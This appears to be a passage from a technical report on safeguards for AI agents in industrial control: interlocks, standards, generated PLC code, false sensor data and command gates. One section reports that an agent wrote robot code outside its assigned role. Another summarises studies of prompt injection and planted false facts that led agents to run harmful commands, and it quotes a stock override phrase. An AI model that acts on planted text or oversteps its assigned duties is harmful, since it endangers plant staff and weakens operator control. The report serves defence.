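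In the June shutdown, the support team initially treated the failures as an equipment problem. Jeffries and colleagues recommend training operators to consider a cyberattack when they handle a fault. In a plant with an agent, if a safety controller trips for no clear reason, staff should disconnect the agent and check what it and its connectors have done before they restart the plant.

### Protection that software cannot change

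Some protective devices have no software to attack. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure overcomes it. A rupture disc is a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure. A hard-wired trip connects a switch to a motor's power supply through relays, and a mechanical stop keeps a valve from opening or closing beyond a fixed point. If the control system and the SIS both fail, the plant's physical design, including such devices, is the final line of defence, according to a description quoted in a Security Affairs report on TRITON.

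Physical limits can also give an agent more freedom. The monitor on the water tank described earlier had to take over at 2.55 m. A mechanical stop at half opening would halve both the fastest rise and the valve's closing time, assuming that flow is proportional to opening. The takeover level becomes

L = 3.0 − 0.01 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 / 2 − 0.05 = 2.80 m

The agent gains 25 cm of usable height, but the tank fills half as fast. An overflow pipe that could carry the full inflow would protect the tank even if the monitor failed.

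Cyber-informed engineering is a method for finding such protections systematically. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* presents it as a supplement to cyber security standards. *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual hazard analysis mostly considers chance failures, so engineers often discard a scenario that needs several independent failures at once. But an attacker can cause all of them together. An agent with access to several valves can do the same without an attacker, if one mistaken diagnosis leads it to move them all the wrong way.

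Lampe, Ohrt and Smith (2025), in *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems*, divide the work into four steps, which they illustrate with a small power grid and its batteries:

1. Define the system's purpose and the functions that serve it.
2. List the data each function uses and the sequence of actions it performs.
3. For each action, work out what would happen if someone blocked or falsified the data, changed the command or corrupted the calculation.
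4. Look for ways to prevent or limit the consequences, through both engineering and cyber security.

In the battery example, a management system disconnects any module whose temperature exceeds a set maximum. At the third step, the engineers would notice that anyone who can raise the maximum can keep an overheating module connected. At the fourth step, they could wire a thermal switch into the supply of the contactor, the heavy relay that connects the module. The switch would disconnect the module at a fixed temperature, whatever maximum the agent had set.

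Idaho National Laboratory prefers to eliminate a hazard, substitute something safer or build in an engineered control before relying on a procedure, which is cheap but less effective. Its engineered controls can include algorithms, which an agent could change if it can reprogram the device they run on. An owner who wants protection from the agent should therefore check that each control is physical or runs on a device the agent can't reach.

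### Where physical devices are missing or too slow

A relief valve cannot handle every kind of pressure rise. A gas or dust explosion can raise pressure within a fraction of a second, before a spring-loaded valve has opened far enough. A runaway reaction can produce gas faster than a valve sized for milder events can release it. Deposits can also block the valve, and under IEC 61511 engineers should consider whether the same deposits could plug the SIS sensors.

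Releasing the pressure can create a new hazard if the contents are toxic or flammable. Many plants send them to a flare, which burns them, but the flare has a limited capacity. IEC 61511 warns that states that are safe individually can be dangerous together, such as when several units relieve to the flare at the same time. Separate operators are unlikely to upset several units at once, but one agent that supervises them all could.

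Relieving pressure doesn't prevent other hazards. If an agent at a waterworks adds too much of a treatment chemical, the pressure stays normal while the water becomes unsafe. A smaller dosing pump would limit the error, but it would also limit the dose when the water needs more. Mechanical stops can keep a robot arm inside its work area, but they can't detect a person who has entered that area.

In such cases the plant depends more on the SIS, which needs sensors and valves fast enough for the hazard. If engineers cannot show that they are, the agent should not control anything that can cause that hazard.

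### Standards and law on AI in safety functions

Whether the SIS may itself contain AI is a separate question from whether the agent can reach it. The main international guidance on this is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control (such as an independent SIS around an agent), and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. Nemko Digital, part of a certification company, points out that the document is a technical report, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

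Its successor is TS 22440, a series of technical specifications. BSI, the British standards body, lists the same three uses in the series' scope. ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, on 11 April 2026.

European law goes further. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires an independent body to assess machine-learning safety components whose behaviour wholly or partly evolves by itself. The AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws. It also classes AI safety components as high-risk if they are used to run critical infrastructure, including supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, logs and human oversight.

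The Act originally set the rules on infrastructure to start on 2 August 2026 and those on products to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so owners should confirm which dates apply to their equipment. The Act counts a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, so an agent could fall under these rules even if its supplier never describes it as a safety product.

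### The case for learned detection of hazards

A conventional interlock compares a measurement with a limit. This works well for pressure, but no simple limit on camera data can identify a person standing next to a robot, whereas a trained model can. A model might also detect from the pattern of vent commands that the reactor's vent is sticking, long before the pressure reaches 4.00 bar. If such a detector caught four out of five developing hazards early enough for the control system to correct them, it would reduce demands from 0.5 a year to 0.1.

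The December 2025 guidance supports part of this argument. CISA lists holding a known safe state as one use of small predictive models in modern controllers, and expects plants to move gradually from fixed limits to detecting more complicated faults. Its warning that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions seems to apply less strongly to a small model with fixed weights and a single task, such as detecting flames. Engineers have much less to test in such a model than in an LLM that reads maintenance notes.

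Hazard detectors are still hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than one hazard in 100, engineers need about 300 tests in a row without a miss. For one in 1,000, they need about 3,000. A simulation could run that many tests quickly, but the results are only as good as the match between simulated and real hazards, and real hazards are rare and often unlike anything in the plant's records. Changes to the model or the process can also make old tests irrelevant.

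False alarms are the other difficulty, and CISA advises owners to compare their rate with the rate of real problems. A detector that checks the process once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If it raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, it causes about five false trips a year, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 real demands. Each trip stops production, and after enough of them somebody may bypass the detector. IEC 61511 requires designers to state the highest acceptable rate of false trips, so engineers can reject a detector that would exceed that rate before they install it.

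A learned detector is easiest to justify when it can start a shutdown but cannot prevent one. The conventional interlock still acts at its own limit, using its own sensor, even if the detector reports normal operation. An LLM could have a similar role outside the SIS, warning the operator or requesting a controlled shutdown through the basic control system. Neither role requires permission to reset a trip, set a bypass or change a limit.

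## What changes if the agent writes the control program?

An agent that writes control code can affect equipment it has no connection to. Suppose the agent sits behind a data diode and only drafts programs. An engineer downloads one to a PLC, which carries out the agent's logic many times a second with no further approval. The trust boundary is at the last check before the download, because the program is a trusted component once it runs.

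### Commands and the rules that judge them

A gate can check each command as it arrives. But program code, tuning values, alarm limits and the gate's own conditions are rules that determine how the plant responds to many later measurements or commands, and usually nothing checks a rule again when it applies.

Changing one number can be enough to cause harm. The simulated reactor's pressure controller has a gain of −0.10. If an agent wrote 0.10 instead and the pressure rose 0.3 bar above its setpoint, K·e would be 0.10 × (−0.3) = −0.03, so the controller would start to close the vent when it should open it. Raising an alarm limit moves no equipment, but the operator learns of the problem later. The monitor on the water tank took over at 2.55 m. If an agent changed that number to 2.95, the monitor would still follow its rule, but the water could reach 3.40 m, above the 3.0 m limit.

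Mistakes in rules can also stay hidden longer. A bad setpoint usually shows up in the measurements within minutes or hours, but a faulty interlock can go unnoticed for years, until the first time it has to act. An owner should therefore grant the authority to write rules separately from the authority to change setpoints.

### One interlock, from request to running program

Suppose an engineer asks an agent for an interlock on the water tank, which now has an outlet: "Close the inlet valve when the level reaches 2.55 m, and keep it closed until an operator presses reset." The interlock will run in the basic control system, not in the SIS. The agent replies in Structured Text, a common PLC language:

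```
IF Level >= 2.55 THEN
    Tripped := TRUE;
ELSIF Reset THEN
    Tripped := FALSE;
END_IF;
CloseValve := Tripped;
```

The PLC runs these lines once per scan, or pass through its cycle. `Tripped` keeps its value from one scan to the next, so the valve stays closed after the level falls. A careful plant would take the request through ten steps:

| Step | Errors it can find | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
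| Specification | Vague or contradictory requirements | Somebody knows everything the interlock has to do |
| Code generation | None by itself | The model has understood the request |
| Compilation | Bad syntax, wrong data types, missing variables | The compiler treats the language as the controller does |
| Static checks | Outputs that no line sets, or that two lines set differently | The mistake leaves a recognisable pattern in the text |
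| Model checking | Any sequence of inputs that breaks a stated property | The properties are right, and the model of the controller is accurate |
| Simulation | Wrong behaviour of the program and plant together | The simulated plant resembles the real one, and the tests cover the conditions that matter |
| Hardware test | Wrong units, wiring or timing on a real controller | The test rig matches the plant |
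| Human review | Missing requirements and unsuitable designs | The reviewer knows the plant and has time |
| Signed download | Changes to the file after approval | The agent can't use the signing key, and something verifies the signature |
| Rollback | None, but it shortens the life of a bad program | The old program can take over from the plant's current state |

Model checking needs a property precise enough for a computer to test. Here it could be

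Level ≥ 2.55 → CloseValve

which means that if the measured level is at least 2.55 m, the command to close the valve is on at the end of the scan. A model checker searches the states the program can reach for a counterexample. It would find none in the code above. But suppose the agent had tested `Reset` first and the level second. That version compiles, and it passes the obvious test, in which the level rises and the valve closes. The model checker would still report a counterexample: level 2.60 m, reset on, close command off. A reset button that stuck down would disable the interlock.

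Suppose a pump feeds the inlet valve. When the interlock closes the valve, the pump keeps pushing against it and may overheat. The request did not mention the pump, so no property covers it, and the proof succeeds. A longer search wouldn't help, because the program does what its specification requires. An engineer who knows the pipework might notice the problem, and a simulation might reveal it if the model includes the pump's temperature.

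Later steps reveal different mistakes. If the level signal arrives in centimetres, the interlock trips at 2.55 cm, which a hardware test would reveal at once. Rollback can also clear a trip on some controllers, because loading a program sets its variables back to their starting values. If the interlock has tripped and the level has since fallen to 2.50 m, `Tripped` becomes false and the valve can open, although nobody has pressed reset.

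Timers weaken proofs further. An engineer might add a five-second delay to keep splashes from tripping the interlock. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification* (Dantas, 2026) found that verification tools disagree even on what a standard timer does. A proof that holds for the tool's timer could therefore fail for the controller's.

### How often generated programs work

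Three benchmarks test generated control programs in different ways. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight LLMs 301 small programming tasks, using four generation methods, and compared each program's outputs with a reference program's after every scan. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which an agent writes code, runs checks and repairs what fails. It used seven models on 117 separate program blocks and on 65 sections of existing plant projects. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected generated programs to simulated conveyors, grippers and motors, so each command changed the measurements the program read next.

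| Test | Compiled | Met formal properties | Outputs matched a reference | Completed the plant task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 301 small tasks, eight models | 84% | – | 72% | – |
| 117 program blocks, seven models | 99% | 73% | – | – |
| 65 project sections, seven models | 89% | – | 52 out of 100 | – |
| 100 simulated plant tasks, GPT-5.5 alone | – | – | – | 63% |

The tasks differ, so the rows are not a ranking. Within each of the first three rows, many programs that compiled failed the harder test.

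The 73% is also hard to interpret. Tu and colleagues counted a program as verified if it met at least 80% of its properties. The tasks had about five properties each, so a program could fail the most important one and still pass. They also counted every inconclusive result as a failure, which could make the figure too low. In a separate check on 32 programs with timers, their verifier was inconclusive on all 174 properties.

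The properties were often wrong. Before the test, PLC engineers audited the 117 tasks, which came from an earlier benchmark, and found defects in the grading criteria of 43. The team eventually revised 53. Engineers who write a plant's properties in a hurry are unlikely to do better.

Tests that run the program can miss errors if they check its outputs too rarely. Chen and colleagues studied 157 program results with wrong outputs. Checking every fifth scan missed 34 of them, and checking only the last scan missed 98. In one case, a program set the wrong outputs for two scans before a reset hid the mistake. An error that brief would hardly affect a valve that takes 20 seconds to close, but it could start a fast machine.

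The programs controlled the plant much less reliably when they had to coordinate more activities. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, succeeded in 84% of Kim and colleagues' easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment. On the hard motion-control tasks, 65% of its runs broke a safety constraint. In a typical mistake, the program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, but still within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece. This mistake is easy to miss in the code because the commands are in the right order.

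### When the code and its proof share a mistake

One program that Kim and colleagues tested passed its formal checks but could never have worked. It had to release a workpiece onto a receiver. A sensor signal confirmed that the receiver had the workpiece, but the agent took it to mean that the receiver was ready, so the program waited for confirmation of receipt before letting go. The same system had generated the properties that the program was checked against, and they contained the same misreading. The model checker allowed the signal to turn on at any time, so it found no error. In the simulated plant, the signal could turn on only after the release, so the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans.

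Formal checks can still be useful. The same code-writing system produced verified programs for 11 of the 100 tasks. These succeeded in 37 of 40 test cases with no safety violations, and the gripper program apparently accounts for all three failures. Where verification ran out of time, programs succeeded in 148 of 354 cases and broke a safety constraint in 85. Some of this gap is probably because the verified tasks were easier, since simple programs are easier to verify.

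Having the agent test its own work also helps, within limits. Chen and colleagues had each model write tests first and then, in a separate context, five candidate programs. Compiler feedback and the tests together raised the success rate from 74.6% to 83.3%. However, Chen and colleagues warn that a model can repeat the same misunderstanding in the tests and the programs. In one refinery task, Tu and colleagues required an output of 500 for low flow and 2,500 for a faulty transmitter. The agent's draft compiled but gave 2,500 in both cases. A test on the running program exposed the error, and the agent repaired it.

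The gains from these generate-and-check systems do not carry over reliably from one benchmark to another. When Kim and colleagues adapted four of them, including SemaPLC, none consistently outperformed a single request to GPT-5.5. Someone other than the agent should therefore write at least the properties and tests that a program must satisfy before it reaches the plant.

### The proposal for "AI-native" control

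*From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents do far more than draft code for engineers. Today, engineers choose a controller, install it, program it and commission it, and a new task can require them to repeat all four stages. The paper argues that customised products and unstable supply chains make such changes too frequent for this approach. In an "AI-native" system, agents would read the task, generate a control application for it, decide where to run it, deploy it and revise it when the task changes.

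Conventional program logic, rather than the LLM, would drive the actuators, which avoids the problem of speed and makes the behaviour repeatable. But the agent would still have authority over the rules, and in this proposal the agents also run the checks and carry out the deployment.

The paper's demonstration used three coloured lights in place of a conveyor motor, a sensor and a robot arm. The agent wrote, deployed and later revised a sorting program without manual help. This shows that the software steps can run in sequence, but the demonstration didn't test for physical failures, such as dropping a workpiece or taking too long to stop.

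Liu, Zhou and colleagues (*AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, 2026) used a physical workstation with a conveyor, a small robot and a camera. Three agents, all using the LLM DeepSeek V4 Pro, controlled the engineering work. They first built a program that moved blocks to storage positions in sequence. They then added the camera so that the program could sort blocks by shape or colour, and finally changed it to pick up only cubes and let everything else pass. All three versions worked in the demonstrated trials, which tested feasibility and did not measure a success rate.

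Liu and colleagues are frank about what went wrong along the way:

- An agent's report concluded that the program would miss no sensor signals while it processed an image, because it had told the conveyor to stop. The agent had checked the order of the commands but not how long the conveyor took to stop.
- One version kept reading the sensors while the robot moved, and the next one waited for the robot to finish. The records did not explain the change, so a reviewer could not tell whether it was deliberate.
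- The controller agent wrote robot motion code itself, although its instructions gave that job to the robot agent. It handed the work over only after a reminder.
- An agent blamed communication settings for a fault until an outside request led it to inspect the raw data. Its own program was reading five bytes of a six-byte reply.

The third problem is the most worrying for an owner, because a written division of duties did not control which agent did what. Liu and colleagues conclude that the system has to enforce such limits when an agent acts.

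### The same change control as human code?

The opposing view is that generated code should go through the plant's existing change control, the procedure for recording, testing and approving a change before it takes effect. A plant depends on a program in the same way no matter who wrote it. CISA expects more devices that use AI to engineer and modify control, and its guidance recommends a test installation before deployment where possible.

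The EU's Machinery Regulation requires designs that prevent both machines and operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. Machines must also collect evidence of software changes, and manufacturers must enable a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. A robot sorting cell would probably fall under these rules. An agent could still propose revisions to the control program, but unrecorded or unchecked revisions would be hard to defend.

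SemaPLC shows how software can enforce part of this. Any edit, however small, cancels all earlier check results, and the system compares a digital fingerprint of the delivered file with that of the last version that compiled. An engineer can add their approval by signing that exact file, and the controller or download tool then rejects any other. Many older controllers can't verify signatures, so plants that use them depend on the download tool and a physical key switch.

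Change control need not cancel the time saved on writing code. Some of Tu and colleagues work at the robot maker KUKA, which has built the system into its engineering software. Development time in internal projects was reportedly 45% shorter on average, although this was not a controlled comparison. The code still goes into operation only if it passes plant-specific tests and commissioning by engineers.

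Requiring review reduces the flexibility that the AI-native proposal promises, since an agent can revise a program in minutes and a proper review may take days. An owner can recover some of that flexibility by deciding in advance which changes need new code. On the sorting workstation, engineers could approve one program that sorts by either shape or colour, and let the agent choose between them through a gate. The revision to pick up only cubes changed when the conveyor stopped and when the robot moved, so it should go through every step again.

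## What if the measurements or text behind a decision are false?

Every check described so far depends on accurate inputs. An operator relies on the screen, a gate on the plant's reported state, a monitor on its level sensor, and an interlock on its own instrument. If those inputs are false, a check can work as designed and still let a harmful command through.

### A pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar low

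In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, the sensor that feeds the reactor's pressure controller starts to read 1.2 bar too low. The true pressure is still 3.0 bar, but the controller receives 1.8 and calculates an error of 1.2 bar. With a gain of −0.10 per bar, K·e is −0.12, so the vent command moves 0.12 towards closed. The running sum lowers it further, by almost 0.007 in the first minute. Hydrogen accumulates until the reading is back at 3.0 bar, when the true pressure would be

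3.0 + 1.2 = 4.2 bar

An interlock with its own accurate sensor trips before then, at a true pressure of 4.00 bar. The operator's screen then shows 2.8 bar, which is below normal, so the trip looks like a mistake. An operator or an agent could easily blame the safety system and ask for a reset, although the control sensor is at fault. An interlock that shared the faulty sensor would not trip until the true pressure reached 5.2 bar.

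A gate that reads the faulty control sensor still accepts a request for 3.15 bar under the margin rule described earlier. But when that sensor reads 3.15 bar, the true pressure is 4.35 bar, at which the second interlock stops the plant. The agent can even support its request with a genuine log entry. The log's digital fingerprints can expose tampering, but not readings that were already wrong when they were recorded.

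Vyas and Mercangöz give their interlocks the true state of the simulated process, so sensor faults cannot affect them. Interlocks in real plants have to rely on instruments, which can drift or become blocked. A technician who miscalibrates the control sensor may also make the same mistake with the safety sensor.

### Faults, stale data, estimates and falsification

A broken sensor is only one reason for a false input, and each cause needs a different defence:

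| Cause | Example at the reactor | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | The pressure reads 1.2 bar too low | A second, independent sensor |
| Stale data | The last reading stays on the screen after a network link fails | A time stamp |
| Poor estimate | The software assumes that a sticking vent can still open fully | A comparison of predicted and measured behaviour |
| Falsification | An intruder replaces the true reading with 3.0 bar | A measurement that the intruder can't reach |

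The error in a stale reading depends on how much the process has changed since the sensor took the reading. The level in the water tank described earlier can rise by 0.02 m per second, so a reading that is 30 seconds old could be 0.6 m too low. The risk is greater for an agent that uses the historian's copy outside the plant, because data reaches that copy late.

No plant measures everything, so some values must be estimated. Simulating Vyas and Mercangöz's plant requires starting values for 41 quantities that change over time, but their monitoring system receives 34 process measurements, some of which are of other quantities. Because their plant was itself simulated, Vyas and Mercangöz could copy the missing values from it. At a real plant, software would have to estimate them, along with the condition of every valve and pump.

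Falsification is harder to detect than a fault because an attacker can choose values that look normal. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, attacked the controllers of uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. One version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it tampered with the valves. The operators saw normal readings, and the protective program on the attacked controller received the same recording, so nothing in its input would have triggered it. A capable AI agent reading that data would also have reported normal operation.

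### Checking one measurement against another

A plant with two pressure sensors can tell that one is wrong but not which. With a third, it can use the middle value. If the sensors read 3.0, 4.2 and 4.2 bar, the middle value is 4.2, and the faulty sensor has no effect. This fails if two sensors go wrong together, which could happen if they share a blocked pipe or if an intruder controls the server that collects all three readings. Sensors that work on different principles and use separate connections are less likely to fail together.

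Physical laws provide another check. At a constant temperature, the pressure in the simulated reactor is proportional to the amount of hydrogen in it. A real drop from 3.0 to 1.8 bar would mean that 40% of the hydrogen had escaped. If the reading drops that far within a minute and the flow through the vent has not risen, a false reading is more likely than a real drop.

The clue is less obvious once the controller has brought the reading back to 3.0 bar. The reading is then normal, but the vent is unusually closed, which should make an operator suspicious. If no interlock has acted and the flow through the vent is proportional to its opening times the pressure, the vent must still release the same amount of hydrogen, but at the actual pressure of 4.2 bar it needs only 3.0 / 4.2, or about 71%, of its usual opening.

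Vyas and Mercangöz's monitoring system looks for such inconsistencies statistically. It uses 3,040 samples of normal operation to calculate how the measurements and the controllers' outputs usually vary together. It confirms a fault when three consecutive samples, taken half a minute apart, break that pattern. In a test, it confirmed the 1.2 bar error within a minute, long before the error had much effect on how the plant was running. A slow drift is harder to distinguish from normal variation than a sudden jump like this one, and an attacker who understands the process can falsify several readings so that they agree.

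A digital signature shows which device sent a reading and that nobody changed it on the way. A time stamp inside the signed message reveals when someone resends an old reading. Neither helps if the sensor is wrong or if an attacker controls the device that signs the data, as the Stuxnet malware took over industrial controllers. Many older sensors send only an electric current, which can't carry a signature. Operators can test for a replay by making a small change to a setpoint, because a simple recording won't reflect the change.

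The strongest defence is to give the agent, the gate and the safety system separate measurements. If the agent reads the historian's copy and the gate reads the control sensor directly, false data in the historian misleads only the agent. A fault in the control sensor can still mislead both, but not a safety system with its own sensor. The gate can also receive the safety sensor's reading over a one-way link and refuse pressure changes unless

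|p_control − p_safety| ≤ d

where d is the largest disagreement that engineers consider normal. With d at 0.2 bar, an error of 1.2 bar would block every such request until somebody had inspected the sensors. A plant whose safety system already has its own pressure sensor would need only the link.

### Text that a model treats as an instruction

False measurements or text can mislead an agent about the plant's condition, and text can also change what the agent tries to do through prompt injection, as described earlier. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) warns that text planted on web pages can make an agent suppress or falsify information.

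A plant agent reads text from many outside sources. Contractors write maintenance tickets, suppliers write manuals, and a log entry may repeat whatever another program sent. Even an alarm description is free text typed into a configuration file. Dehghantanha lists the private document collections that agents search as one of the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system. A planted passage in a manual could go unnoticed for months, until a fault leads the agent to look up that page.

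*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, by the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet (2025), describes an attack on a mock-up of a Siemens supervisory system. A freely available connector let an LLM read and write the system's values, and hidden instructions made the LLM act on the mock-up in ways the user did not intend. The test showed that the attack is possible but did not measure how often it would succeed in a plant.

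In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in logs that eight models used to investigate faults in cloud software. When the models were allowed to fix problems, the share of trials in which they ran the planted command ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. When told only to investigate and report, seven of the models ran it in fewer than 2% of trials, but Llama still ran it in 30%. An instruction not to act is therefore no substitute for the read-only access described earlier.

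Recognising an attack did not always keep a model from running potentially dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the planted text in 72% of trials and never ran the planted command, but it ran other potentially dangerous commands in 19% of trials. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, some of which reported completed repairs. Plant maintenance records are full of such reports, so an agent that mistakes "opened the blowdown valve" for an instruction could cause an accident without any attacker.

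Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes Meta's rule of thumb that an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The rule mainly addresses data theft, so a plant would still need the earlier safeguard of holding setpoint changes after the agent has read untrusted text.

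### False facts are harder to resist than commands

An attacker can manipulate an agent with false information instead of orders. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues planted plausible but false explanations of faults in the records that IT-operations agents read. In 90% of 180 trials, agents using GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 recommended or carried out the harmful remedy the attacker wanted. In a smaller comparison, standard prompt-injection phrases never worked.

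The agents often added true details that they had looked up themselves, such as the exact version of a program. These details made the false diagnosis more convincing. They could also weaken human approval as a safeguard, because an operator who checked them would find them correct.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) found the same weakness in industrial paperwork. It tested five models on six tasks, including turning sensor logs and technicians' notes into maintenance work orders. Of 3,000 attacks, 65.1% succeeded. The success rate was 57.0% when the planted text was inside the source document. The most resistant model, a version of Claude Sonnet, accepted false facts in 45% of trials but followed at most 5% of attacks of any other type. Across all five models, false facts succeeded in 97% of the maintenance trials.

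Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like ordinary work because technicians correct wrong values every day, whereas a request to ignore all previous instructions is suspicious. Their test documents were synthetic, and they did not measure whether anyone would have noticed the errors later.

Planted text can mislead even an agent that only summarises alarms. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini was substantially more vulnerable to text planted in security logs when it summarised the logs than when it classified them or recommended a response. An operator may approve a command because of a false summary.

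Newer models resist planted instructions better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases in one general test, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This improvement may not extend to false facts. If a note contains the false claim that technicians repaired a vent yesterday, even a capable model can't detect the error unless it has another source to check.

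Pasquini and colleagues blocked their own attack by removing any text that outsiders could have written before passing the records to the agents. This did not noticeably reduce the agents' performance, because such text is seldom needed to diagnose a software fault. The method should suit a plant's automatic logs, but maintenance notes are mostly free text, and removing it would leave little to read. The plant can instead let the agent use these notes to decide what to investigate, but require a measurement before the agent changes anything.

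### What a fixed gate can resist

As the command-gate theorem implies, persuasive text cannot change what a gate with fixed rules allows. Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NetInjectBench* on agents that manage computer networks, placing false instructions, including fake approvals and emergencies, in tickets, alerts, logs and manuals. Three small models faced 80 attacks each. The researchers also tested some of the defences on genuine, approved changes, which a useful defence must let through.

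| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Useful actions on approved changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 100% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 18.3% | – |
| Second LLM as judge | 10.0% | – |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the approval record | 0% | 100% |

The gate allowed a change only if a separate record showed a current approval for that device and that exact change. Its perfect score follows largely from the design, because none of the attacks came with a genuine approval. Shayoni and colleagues acknowledge that the gate could not recognise a forged approval if an attacker gained access to the records.

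A gate for a reactor depends on its data even more, because it needs an accurate measurement as well as a valid approval. A manager can create a valid approval by signing it, but a recorded pressure of 3.0 bar may differ from the actual pressure in the reactor. An attacker who can't forge the approval may still be able to falsify the measurement.

*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for gateways that connect small devices to a network. LLM agents propose protective measures, and a fixed program chooses from a catalogue of ten. Manipulated data can change the proposals, but it can't add a measure to the catalogue. However, the program also checks whether the gateway has enough processing power, memory, time and energy, using figures from the gateway's own data. If an attacker falsified those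 figures, the program could approve measures that overload the gateway.

Engineers can look for such gaps by listing everything a gate reads and who or what can write to each item. For the reactor, the list would include the pressure, the operating mode, the approval record and the flag that marks a measurement as verified. If the agent or its connector can write to any of these, the agent can influence its own check.

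### When the digital twin and the plant disagree

A digital twin can be wrong even if every measurement is right. Catalysts age, pipes collect deposits and valves wear, but its equations stay the same until someone updates them. The gates in the simulated plants used perfect twins, so those experiments provide no evidence of how much such errors matter.

A gate can allow for them by widening its safety margin. It admits a command only if

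y + ε ≤ L

where y is the highest value the twin predicts, L is the limit and ε is an allowance for the twin's error. Suppose the twin predicts a peak of 3.70 bar against the limit of 4.00. With an allowance of 0.15 bar, the worst expected pressure is 3.85, and the gate admits the command. If deposits in the vent make recent predictions less accurate and the allowance rises to 0.35, the worst expected pressure is 4.05, and the gate rejects the same command.

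Engineers can set the allowance by storing each 30-minute prediction, comparing it with what happened, and choosing a value that covers 99 errors in 100. Most of these comparisons will come from normal operation, but the gate needs the twin most during an upset. The allowance should be larger when there is a fault or the plant is in a condition with few past comparisons. If no reasonable allowance would cover the twin's errors, the gate should stop using the predictions and refer the affected commands to an operator.

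ADMIT's T4 check compares a simulation of the command with a simulation of doing nothing, which cancels part of the error. If both simulations underestimate the pressure by 0.3 bar, the difference between them is still about right. The separate check against the 4.00 bar limit doesn't cancel this error, so it needs the full allowance for error.

Automatic recalibration can hide a fault that the twin would otherwise reveal. With the sensor reading 1.2 bar low, the vent appears to hold 3.0 bar at only 71% of its usual opening. Software that adjusts the twin to fit this data could give the simulated vent 40% more capacity. The twin would then match the readings again but greatly overestimate how much gas the real vent can release. Valves rarely gain capacity with age, so an engineer should inspect the sensor and the vent before the software applies such a correction.

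## Where have operating facilities put the boundary?

In working plants, the AI systems that move valves and run cooling equipment are mostly learned controllers, which turn measurements into numerical outputs. Facilities have given LLM agents less freedom, and most of these agents advise people or choose from a short list of permitted actions. The most detailed account of their use comes from a scientific laboratory, not a factory. Nearly all the published performance figures are claims by companies that sell or use the systems.

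### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended more efficient settings for data-centre cooling. Operators decided whether to follow each recommendation. By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several sites.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), DeepMind's own account, attributes the change to the operators. They had learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The new system makes a decision every five minutes, so an operator carrying out each one by hand would have to act 288 times a day.

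For each decision, software in the cloud receives readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different actions. The software discards low-confidence actions and, from the rest, picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies safety constraints written by the operators. It sends this action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own constraints before carrying it out.

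The trust boundary is on site, at the local control system. If the cloud software fails or an intruder takes it over, its commands still have to satisfy the local constraints.

Google also prepared for both checks to fail. The system monitors the cooling continuously, and if the AI breaks a constraint, it automatically and gradually moves control to a neutral state. Operators can leave AI control whenever they like, and conventional local rules then run all of the cooling, like the backup in a Simplex system. Gamble and Gao do not present a proof that these rules can recover from every state.

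Measured against performance before AI control, the energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40% for the earlier system of recommendations. Gamble and Gao say they deliberately kept the direct controller within a narrower operating range, which made it safer but reduced the savings. The two percentages may have different baselines, so the gap between them does not reliably measure the savings lost to the narrower range.

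They planned to widen the range as the technology matured and expected performance to keep improving with more data. One of Google's operators said that AI improves over time, unlike rules. Each improvement also requires testing the controller again.

### A distillation column in Japan

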